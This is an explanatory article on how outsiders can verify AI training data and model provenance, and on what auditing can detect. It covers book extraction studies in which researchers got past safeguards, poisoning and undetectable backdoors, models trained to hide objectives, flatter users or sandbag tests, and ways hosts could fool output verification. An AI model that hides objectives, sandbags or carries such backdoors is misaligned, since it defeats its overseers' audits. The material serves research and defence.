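Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference cannot prove that a developer used a particular text, and that better tests won't solve the problem. The false-positive rate that matters to a court is the probability that the model would have scored as suspiciously if its developer had left the text out. Measuring that would require training the same model many times without the text. Outsiders don't have the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and each run would cost as much as building the original model.

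Testers use substitutes instead, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each. Texts from after the cutoff date differ from earlier ones in ways unrelated to membership. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but it limits the test to a narrow period that may contain none of the training data. For example, a developer with a cutoff of April 2023 might have last crawled a certain newspaper in 2022, so its articles from March 2023 would also be non-members.

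An author could also compare how well the model predicts her published book and her unpublished drafts. But a finished text is usually more polished, which may make it easier to predict. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model whose developer had removed every page of the novels from the training data would still give "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because news articles, fan sites and Wikipedia mention Harry Potter so often. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

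Their standard is demanding, since a civil court doesn't need certainty and can weigh a score alongside other evidence. Still, their argument is hard to refute, because a judge who doesn't know how often the test wrongly implicates developers can't tell how much weight to give its result. Membership inference remains useful where a false alarm does little harm or where the tester controls the training. Zhang and colleagues accept it for laboratory measurements of how well a privacy technique works, and for picking out passages that a person then checks by other means.

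### Marker texts planted in advance

One of the three exceptions Zhang and colleagues allow is a random marker text, often called a canary. A publisher creates a large set of meaningless strings, picks one at random and hides it in a web page where only crawlers are likely to read it. The other strings stay private. When a model comes out, the publisher ranks all the strings by the model's loss on them.

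If the model's developer never used the marker, the model has no reason to favour it over the others. The chance that it ranks among the top k of N strings is then

false-positive rate ≤ k/N

With 1,000 strings, treating a marker in the top 10 as a sign of training gives a false alarm at most 1% of the time. Nobody has to retrain the model to work out these odds, because the publisher chose the marker at random. A meaningless string also avoids the Harry Potter problem, because other people have no reason to write about it.

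The method can't help with anything already published, including most of the books in current lawsuits. The publisher also needs the model's loss on each string, which many commercial APIs don't provide. A developer's cleaning software may delete strings that look like gibberish, and a marker that appears only once may affect the model too little to detect. A low rank is therefore no evidence that the developer avoided the site. Even a high rank doesn't prove that the developer used the site, because the marker could have come from a copy of the page elsewhere.

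Watermarking, another exception, spreads the marker through the text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software writes or rewrites the text to use green words slightly more often than chance. A model trained on enough of this text also uses green words more often, which the publisher can detect by counting them. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which watermarked text was detectable with high confidence even when it made up as little as 5% of the training data. This could help someone who suspects that a small company fine-tuned a model on their data. But GPT-5.2 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, and 5% of that is at least 500 billion tokens, far more than one person could write.

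### Recovering the text itself

Extraction is the remaining exception. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that was not in the prompt, chance is a very poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues give a rough limit on the rate of false positives:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If a passage has 20 places where any of ten words would have fitted, there are 10²⁰ plausible continuations. Even someone who tried a million prompts would have only about one chance in 100 trillion of getting the exact passage by luck. This calculation treats all continuations as equally likely, which they are not, but the chance would still be very small if the estimate were considerably wrong. The calculation doesn't apply to a famous quotation or a standard copyright notice, which the model could have learned from many other places.

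In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that also figured in the case against Anthropic. For each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens an 80% probability would produce the whole passage only about 0.001% of the time.

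By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. About 43% of the book was in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the same model a few words from the opening line and let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings. It generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

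Llama 3.1 70B had memorized less than 2% of most of the books, and smaller models had generally memorized even less. The average for Llama 3.1 70B across random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%, even though the model contains almost all of *1984*. An author therefore needs a test of her own book, because she can't learn much about it from the average or from another author's result.

Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on cases where it should find no memorized books. Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. For a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained, the researchers extracted only the copyright notice and popular quotations from that model. Every other passage had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated. These checks are good evidence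 that the method rarely counts chance matches as memorization.

Companies add safeguards meant to stop their commercial models from reproducing books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and compared everything it then wrote with the original, counting only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. The table gives each model's largest result for the first Harry Potter book.

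| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Claude also produced at least 94% of three other books, two of them out of copyright. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less. The figures don't rank the models by how much they had memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each one and had to get past safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1 but not on the other two. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its weights may contain much more than 4% of the book.

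Evidence from a hosted model can become harder to reproduce. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app. Anyone who plans to rely on an extraction should save the full output and the exact model identifier when they run it.

Extraction shows that the text was in the model's training data, but not where the developer got it. The source could have been a pirated library, a licensed copy or excerpts on fan sites. Cooper and colleagues found that several companies' models had memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing lines widely quoted online. A model that reproduces only those lines may never have been trained on the novel itself. Online excerpts are a much less plausible source when a model reproduces thousands of consecutive words.

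### Why failure proves nothing

Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, which includes Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Kadrey was among the authors who sued Meta over this. Yet in their comparison, Cooper and colleagues extracted less than 0.4% of the novel from any model. Someone who knew only that result might have wrongly concluded that Meta hadn't used the book.

The prompt can also change how much training text is extracted. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% from the same model with 800 tokens. The lower figure was therefore partly due to the limits of the method.

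Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their test had correctly placed near the top of its list. They could not recover any with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Training had changed how the model scored these texts, but not enough to make it likely to reproduce them.

An outsider can therefore sometimes show that a text was in the training data, but has no comparable way to show that it was absent. A developer that claims to have excluded a newspaper's articles can't support the claim by pointing to failed attempts to extract them from the model. It would have to open its records or, in principle, prove how it carried out the training.

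### What a complete list would leave out

If a developer published the address of every page it had used for training, the list would be much better than the summaries the EU now requires, but it still might not show how the model would behave.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. An attacker can create one by slipping "poisoned" documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every size. The largest dataset was over 40 times as big as the smallest, so the poisoned share could be over 40 times smaller. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker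 must control a certain percentage of the data, so a larger model would need more poisoned documents.

Percentage thresholds like those on the EU form won't reliably catch poisoning, because a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller fraction of the total as datasets grow. On a complete list, the poisoned pages would be a few entries among billions, and their addresses wouldn't distinguish them from the rest. The experiments covered models with up to 13 billion weights, and the pattern has not been shown to hold for the largest commercial models. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning.

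Inspecting the documents may not be enough either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The numbers did not mention cats, but the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and worked "Purrfect!" into its answers.

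Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another team later reproduced it in one of Google's Gemma models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning. If that is right, the risk depends on the training method as well as the data. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether the same explanation holds for GPT-4o.

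A reviewer who read every number in that dataset would have found nothing about cats. It would have been more useful to know which model generated the numbers and what instructions it was given. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 does not name some of the models that generated its training data, so a reader could not look for traits those models may have passed on in this way.

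## What can a model's weights reveal about how it was made?

The training data in the subliminal-learning experiment never mentioned cats, but the fine-tuned model's weights held clear signs of a new focus on cats. Researchers found these signs by comparing the model with the original, without looking at the training data.

Even so, weights are much harder to read than source code. Suppose a bank's loan software rejects everyone below a certain income. An auditor with the source code can find the line that sets this rule, read the programmer's comment on it, and look up who added it and when. If the bank used a neural network instead, the same rule might be spread across millions of weights. The auditor would find no line in the file containing the rule, the data it was learned from or its purpose.

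An investigator with the weights has some advantages over a customer with only API access. She can copy the file and run exactly the same model as often as she likes, without the provider seeing her tests. She can also record the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it calculates between reading a text and answering, and alter them to see how the answer changes.

### Tests of descent

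A company can fine-tune another developer's model and sell the result under a new name. Investigators who can get both sets of weights can usually detect this, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's finished weights and the result stays measurably similar to them. Models trained separately from different random starting weights end up with unrelated weights.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, each with its own set of weights. The test pairs the units of one model with the most similar units of the other. If one model is a copy, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairs will be in random order. The test measures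 the order with a rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is how far apart the two members of a pair are in their layers. With five units, of which only the second and third have swapped places, Σd² is 2 and r is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For unrelated models, r averages zero. The researchers combine the results from all the layers into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the null hypothesis is true.

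The 21 models tested had the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. They form 210 pairs, and the test found all 69 that were related. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta originally used. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

Comparing the models' predictions worked less well. CodeLlama is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

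The test detects only copied weights. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts, it correctly classified them as unrelated. If a company trained a new model to imitate a competitor's answers, the test would classify those two models as unrelated too.

Someone disguising a copy can also shuffle its units, which leaves the answers unchanged but puts the pairs out of order. A more robust version of the test matches the units twice, using two sets of activations that should change order together, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected a copy after the researchers replaced one of the copy's layers and trained the new layer from scratch. They can't prove how often this version gives false alarms, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models it behaved as a valid test should.

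### Evidence from the order of training

A developer who suspects a competitor of using its model often can't get the competitor's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only one thing from the suspect model, the probabilities it gives to certain passages. A tester can also estimate these from the model's answers. But the tester has to know which passages the original developer trained on, and in what order.

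Models tend to memorise recent training text better than older text, so a tester can check whether a suspect model derives from a particular training run by measuring whether it predicts passages from late in that run better than earlier ones. Under the null hypothesis, the model is independent of the run, and the order of the passages should make no difference. Developers usually shuffle their data, so famous or predictable passages are equally likely to come early or late and don't bias the test towards a match. The tester therefore knows the exact false-alarm rate, which ordinary membership inference can't provide.

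The effect is very small, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Over n passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million passages. A correlation of 0.01 would be ten times that.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the test's p-value was at most about one in 100 million. The three Pythia versions that came closest to evading detection were also much worse than the original at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that obscured their origin had also damaged them.

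The researchers also found an apparent error in the documentation of an open model, Pythia-2.8b-deduped. Its developers were supposed to have trained it on a dataset with duplicates removed, but the order test suggests (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that they used the version with duplicates. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, so some of them may have been wrong about its data.

Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who won't publish its training data could disclose the order of just the Wikipedia articles in it, so that outsiders could check a claim of copying without seeing the rest.

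### The model behind Composer 2

On March 19, 2026, Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, launched Composer 2. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) presented the launch as an attempt to keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor described Composer 2 as its own new model and didn't name the outside model it was built on.

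That model was Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. After reports of the connection, Moonshot issued a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), congratulating Cursor and confirming that Kimi was the "foundation" of Composer 2. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss". According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model.

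Cursor and Moonshot now agree on where Composer 2 came from, but a customer could not have established this with either test of descent. Cursor offers the model through its own software, so customers don't have the weights to compare with Kimi's. They also don't know the order of Kimi's training data. Moonshot knows the order and could in principle have run the order test.

Cursor later published a paper on how it trained Composer 2. It used the same method for Composer 2.5, but according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company has not disclosed the data it added to Kimi's.

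### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

A test of descent can identify the base model but not what the fine-tuning taught it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look for this in the activations. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations halfway through each network for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions, they then calculated

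difference = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

The difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning even though the samples were unrelated to it. The researchers interpreted the difference in two ways. First, they identified the words it made most likely, which for the cat model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it was generating text, which exaggerated the effect of the fine-tuning. When they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output included "a cozy cat coffee".

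They then gave this evidence to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which tried to work out how 33 models had been changed. Some had learned false facts, others gave risky financial or medical advice, and others kept a secret word. The agent could also put up to five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, while an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no evidence from activations did so for 39%. The first agent gave a largely complete description of the fine-tuning for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

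The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions slightly by always leaning towards baking. Adding one ordinary text for every ten about the subject weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded the level for naming the broad subject. The researchers also found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

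The method therefore works best on narrow changes, such as secretly training a model to promote one product. Whoever made the change could still hide it by mixing other data into the training, although in some experiments this also made the model learn the false facts less well. The investigator also needs the original model for comparison, which is easy to get for a fine-tuned Llama, but only OpenAI has the original for GPT-5.

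*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method that compares a suspect model with a clean one. It notes that most other detectors work only if the investigator already knows what kind of behaviour to look for.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Developers can also train a model to conceal what it has learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model (software that scores answers during training). They also trained it to hide this objective. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

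A later team reproduced the model and published the result. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model was trained on invented documents and examples of the intended behaviour, followed by a stage that discouraged disclosure. The model learned dozens of habits, all serving the same hidden objective.

The three successes show that people can uncover a concealed objective, at least when they know there is something to find. But access to the weights doesn't guarantee success. In a later experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to deliberately do badly on tests, and another tried to identify them. None of the second team's ten methods worked reliably, including those that examined activations or trained the models further.

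Human teams can't repeat such an experiment once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. Shenoy and colleagues later used the same procedure to test their own tool, the introspection adapter.

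| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Another AI writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Another AI prompts the model to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Another AI gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Introspection adapter | 59% |

Tools that varied the prompts generally helped more than tools that examined activations. Changing activations to encourage honesty made results worse, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Some activation-based tools still helped in particular cases. On one model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in only one of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in eight with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable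 concepts.

Sheshadri and colleagues classify the prompting tools as "black-box" because the tools don't examine activations. But an outside auditor may still need the weights, or special access, to use them, because commercial chat services often don't let customers write the start of an answer or bypass the chat format.

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what fine-tuning has taught it. Shenoy and colleagues trained theirs on about 600 models with known behaviours, then attached it to models it had not been trained on. They report a six-point lead over the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues have since revised that method's score upwards, reducing the lead to about one point. When researchers directly questioned the copy of Marks and colleagues' model, it revealed two of its 52 habits. With the adapter, it revealed 16, but never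 the objective behind them.

The adapter can also reveal problems that are hard to see in the training data. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that answered harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so a company that checked them might have noticed nothing. For seven of the nine models, the adapter led to a correct description of the problem at least once in five attempts, although the description didn't mention the cipher.

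At a 59% success rate, the agent missed the hidden behaviour about two times in five, even with ten guesses. Results also varied with how the models had learned their behaviour. Averaged across all the tools in the original study, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been penalised in training for admitting it. On these models, no tool in that study beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

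The benchmark provides little evidence about false accusations, because every model in it had a hidden problem. Real problems may also be harder to find than implanted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning of the kind they used can leave unusually clear traces.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Better tools would raise these success rates, but no practical inspection method can catch every backdoor if some widely held cryptographic assumptions are true. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

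"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor and keep a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application with a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. On ordinary applications, the model works as well as an honestly trained one. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

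| Which models | What the inspector can examine | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only the answers to chosen inputs | Some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse |
| Networks with one layer of random cosine functions | The weights, the training data and the random numbers used | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| Networks with one layer of random ReLU units, a common type | The same | Finding certain faint patterns hidden in random data is hard |

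The backdoor that works on any classifier uses a digital signature, which lets a computer check that a message came from its stated sender. The company adds a component that treats part of every input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier and gives whatever answer the company wants. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester could try inputs for years without triggering the backdoor. An inspector with the weights might notice the extra component but couldn't find an input that triggers it.

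With cosine functions, even the weights look normal. The model's decision depends on the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

where x is the input, the g's and b's are random numbers chosen at the start, and the w's come from training. The dishonest company follows the agreed method and uses the agreed data, but it picks g's that only look random. When it adds its secret key to x, every cosine shifts by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, all the terms change sign, and the decision is reversed. Telling these g's from truly random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

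An inspection method that could guarantee a model had no backdoors would have to detect this one, so anyone with such a method could also solve the lattice problem. That rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that any company has planted such a backdoor in a deployed model. Inspectors can still find cruder backdoors.

The strongest proofs apply to networks with a single hidden layer that stays random, whereas developers train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result for inspectors with full access as a proof of concept. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but it assumes that the developer scrambles the finished model to make it unreadable, which isn't normal practice. It also relies on a more demanding form of cryptography.

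An attacker who can only tamper with training data has fewer options than a dishonest developer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns entirely from labelled examples of what should and shouldn't trigger them. If a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and a similar number of labelled examples can learn it the same way, by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. But the defender must already have examples that trigger the backdoor, so the result helps only after someone has discovered the attack.

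Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training as well as the finished model. The company would have to prove that it ran the agreed method on the agreed data and that its random numbers were truly random, since it could compromise the model by tampering with those numbers alone. This would suit a bank that specifies the training itself and only rents the company's computers. It's much harder when the bank relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train the model.

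## Can a provider prove what it is running?

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that a provider could prove how it trained a model. A provider can also offer evidence of which model is answering. This evidence can be much stronger than anything a customer could learn by testing outputs, but it requires the provider's cooperation. The simplest methods identify a model file, while more demanding ones link that file to a particular answer or to the training that produced the file.

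### Signed files and lists of components

Users can check a downloaded model against its published hash, but an attacker who replaces the file on a website can often also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature makes this much harder. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact hash.

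The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing software in April 2025. A downloadable model usually consists of many files, including the weights in several parts, the settings and the tokenizer. The software computes a hash for each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list, and the check fails if even one weight has changed.

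A software bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that other software can read. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for AI models and datasets, so a company can record a model's version, supplier, hash and training data. If researchers later find illegal images in a dataset, the company can search its lists for every product that depends on that dataset. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, proposed in August 2025 that every list include a hash of each component. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have also worked on common guidance for AI.

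But the supplier writes the list and can leave things out. A signature shows who made the claims but not whether they are true. Even an honest record can omit something important. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe software that hashes a model's main weights and the factors that scale its internal numbers, but they point out that a complete record would also have to fix the tokenizer, the rule for picking tokens and the version of the inference software.

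None of this shows which model a remote server is running. A host can keep a correctly signed model on its disk and answer with another one. Replicate's hash-named versions are the closest existing practice. An evaluator who records the hash still has to trust Replicate to serve the matching model, so Abraham and Bucknall overstate what the hash provides when they say the evaluator can later verify that the served model is identical, bit for bit. If a host also signed every answer together with the version's hash, customers would at least have lasting evidence of which version it claimed to have used.

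### Rerunning a random sample

Someone who has the weights can check an answer by repeating the calculation. Checking every answer would be expensive, so the verifier checks a random sample:

1. The provider answers each request and immediately sends a commitment, such as a hash of the prompt, the answer and some of the model's internal values. The commitment keeps these secret, but the provider can't change them later without breaking the match.
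2. The verifier then chooses at random which requests to check.
3. The provider hands over the records for those requests. The verifier compares them with the commitments and reruns the model.

If a share f of the runs is false, and the verifier recognises every false run it checks, the chance of catching at least one in k checks is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of runs are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, the same chance a customer would have of catching a host that diverts 1% of requests. Those 300 checks are about as effective for a billion answers as for a hundred thousand. But if a provider falsifies only one answer in a million, they have a 0.03% chance of finding one. Sampling can expose a host that routinely cuts costs, but it offers little protection for a single important answer, such as a medical diagnosis.

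The verifier can also make up for a weak check by repeating it. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a check that recognises only 1% of the false answers, with no false alarms. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. About 3,000 audits, a small number for a service that handles billions of requests a day, are enough for a 95% chance of exposing it at least once.

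The provider has to commit to a record of its work before it knows which parts the verifier will check. Some systems use the commitment to calculate which parts to check. A dishonest provider can then create a partly false record, see which parts the formula selects, and try again until it selects none of the false ones. Lim and Yong tested this attack on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. They recommend selecting the parts with a random number from outside the provider, supplied only after the provider has registered a single commitment for the request.

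### Allowing for rounding differences

Because chips round numbers differently, an honest provider and an honest verifier rarely get exactly the same internal values. The verifier therefore needs a measure that tolerates rounding differences but still detects a different model.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest activations in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. The provider records the 128 largest values once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. The verifier runs the model over the finished text and compares its own values with those in the proof. Computers store these numbers in two parts, an exponent for the rough size and a mantissa for the precise digits. The verifier accepts the proof if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close where the exponents match.

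In tests on different chips and software, honest runs never produced more than 28 mismatched exponents. When the researchers secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, every run produced at least 67 mismatches. The method also distinguished four models from one another without error.

Those changes were fairly large, though. The researchers found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and they expect minor prompt edits or light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

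The verifier can process a finished answer all at once, which is much faster than generating it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model with help from computers it didn't control. Validators checked the text those computers generated up to 100 times faster than it took to produce. The project rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work. Since the computers' owners didn't know which batches the validators would check, they had a reason to do all of them honestly.

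A host could get around TOPLOC by having a cheaper model generate an answer, then running the advertised model over the finished text to obtain the right activations. This would still save money, because processing a text takes less computation than generating it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that matching activations show only that the advertised model could have processed the text, not that it generated it.

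Their own method also checks how the provider picked each token. Many inference programs add a random number to every token's score and choose the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

If the provider shares the seed for its random numbers, the verifier can recreate them. It then calculates

margin = highest total − total for the token the provider wrote

Suppose the verifier's calculation gives "lease" a total of 6.02 and "contract" 6.00, but the provider wrote "contract". The margin is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider had written a word with a total of 1.50, the margin of 4.52 would be suspicious. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens.

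Honest runs matched the verifier's choice for over 98% of tokens. The test needed only 300 tokens of output to distinguish 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). Subtler changes, such as reducing the precision of the values a model stores about earlier text, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The test was less sensitive when the verifier had to accept several kinds of chip and server set-up as honest. In that case, the standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the advertised 1.0 on one model with 30 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed activations. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit models. It doesn't require a shared seed, but it can't check how the provider chose the tokens.

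A customer can use the token test without a shared seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness. However, a dishonest host could use the right model only for those requests. Both versions of the test require the model's weights, so outsiders can run them only on open models. A company with a closed model could still use them to find faults on its own servers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the token test detected a simulated bug that picked one token in 100 at random from the most likely candidates. This bug was somewhat like Anthropic's token-selection bug in 2025.

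Guo and colleagues propose a way to audit closed models. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the full-precision weights. For each audited request, the developer proves how far the token scores it used were from those the full-precision model would have produced. The auditor sees these distances but not the weights. Substituting another model usually makes the distances larger, and running at low precision makes them more spread out.

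The method can also detect charges for hidden "thinking" tokens that the model never produced. In a prototype, it reduced the number of tokens the service could process by about 1%. The researchers assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's.

### Trusted hardware

A provider can also use hardware that reports which software it has loaded. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer in which the processor shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the people who administer it. Cai and colleagues describe how to run a language model inside one. The evidence runs from the chip to the answer in these steps:

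1. The chipmaker gives each processor a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the processor measures the core of the operating system and its start-up settings, which means that it computes their hashes. That software then checks the hash of the disk, and the inference program on the disk checks the hash of the weights.
3. The inference program creates its own pair of keys. The processor signs a report, called an attestation, containing its measurements and the program's public key.
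4. The customer checks the chipmaker's certificate and compares the measurements with those of the published software. The customer then uses the program's public key to set up an encrypted connection, or to check the program's signature on an answer.

Modern language models also need a graphics chip, which has to protect its own memory and communicate securely with the main processor. The inference program has to be open to inspection too, because a customer can't tell from a hash what an unknown program does.

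A developer could keep its weights secret and still let customers confirm that a model's name always refers to the same hash of the weights, so it could not quietly replace them. If a safety report included that hash, readers could also check that the tested weights were the ones now in use. No provider currently makes this check possible. But a router or a safeguard classifier on another server could still change the answer unless the attestation covered it too.

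Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slows a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With a single request at a time, protection reduced the speed from 117 to 99 tokens a second, a loss of 15%. With 64 requests at once, as on a busy service, the loss was under 3%. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for the same type of chip, so the slowdown probably depends a good deal on the workload. They point out that many providers use chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei, and that adopting protected Nvidia chips could require an expensive redesign.

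Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses attestation in a large consumer service. It handles AI requests too demanding for the user's device. Apple records a measurement of each software version in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. Before sending a request, the device checks that the server's attested software is in the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.

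Researchers can examine the logged software, although Apple has published the source code for only part of it. Apple designed the system mainly to protect privacy. The log makes it hard to give one person a secretly altered version, but users still have to trust Apple's hardware.

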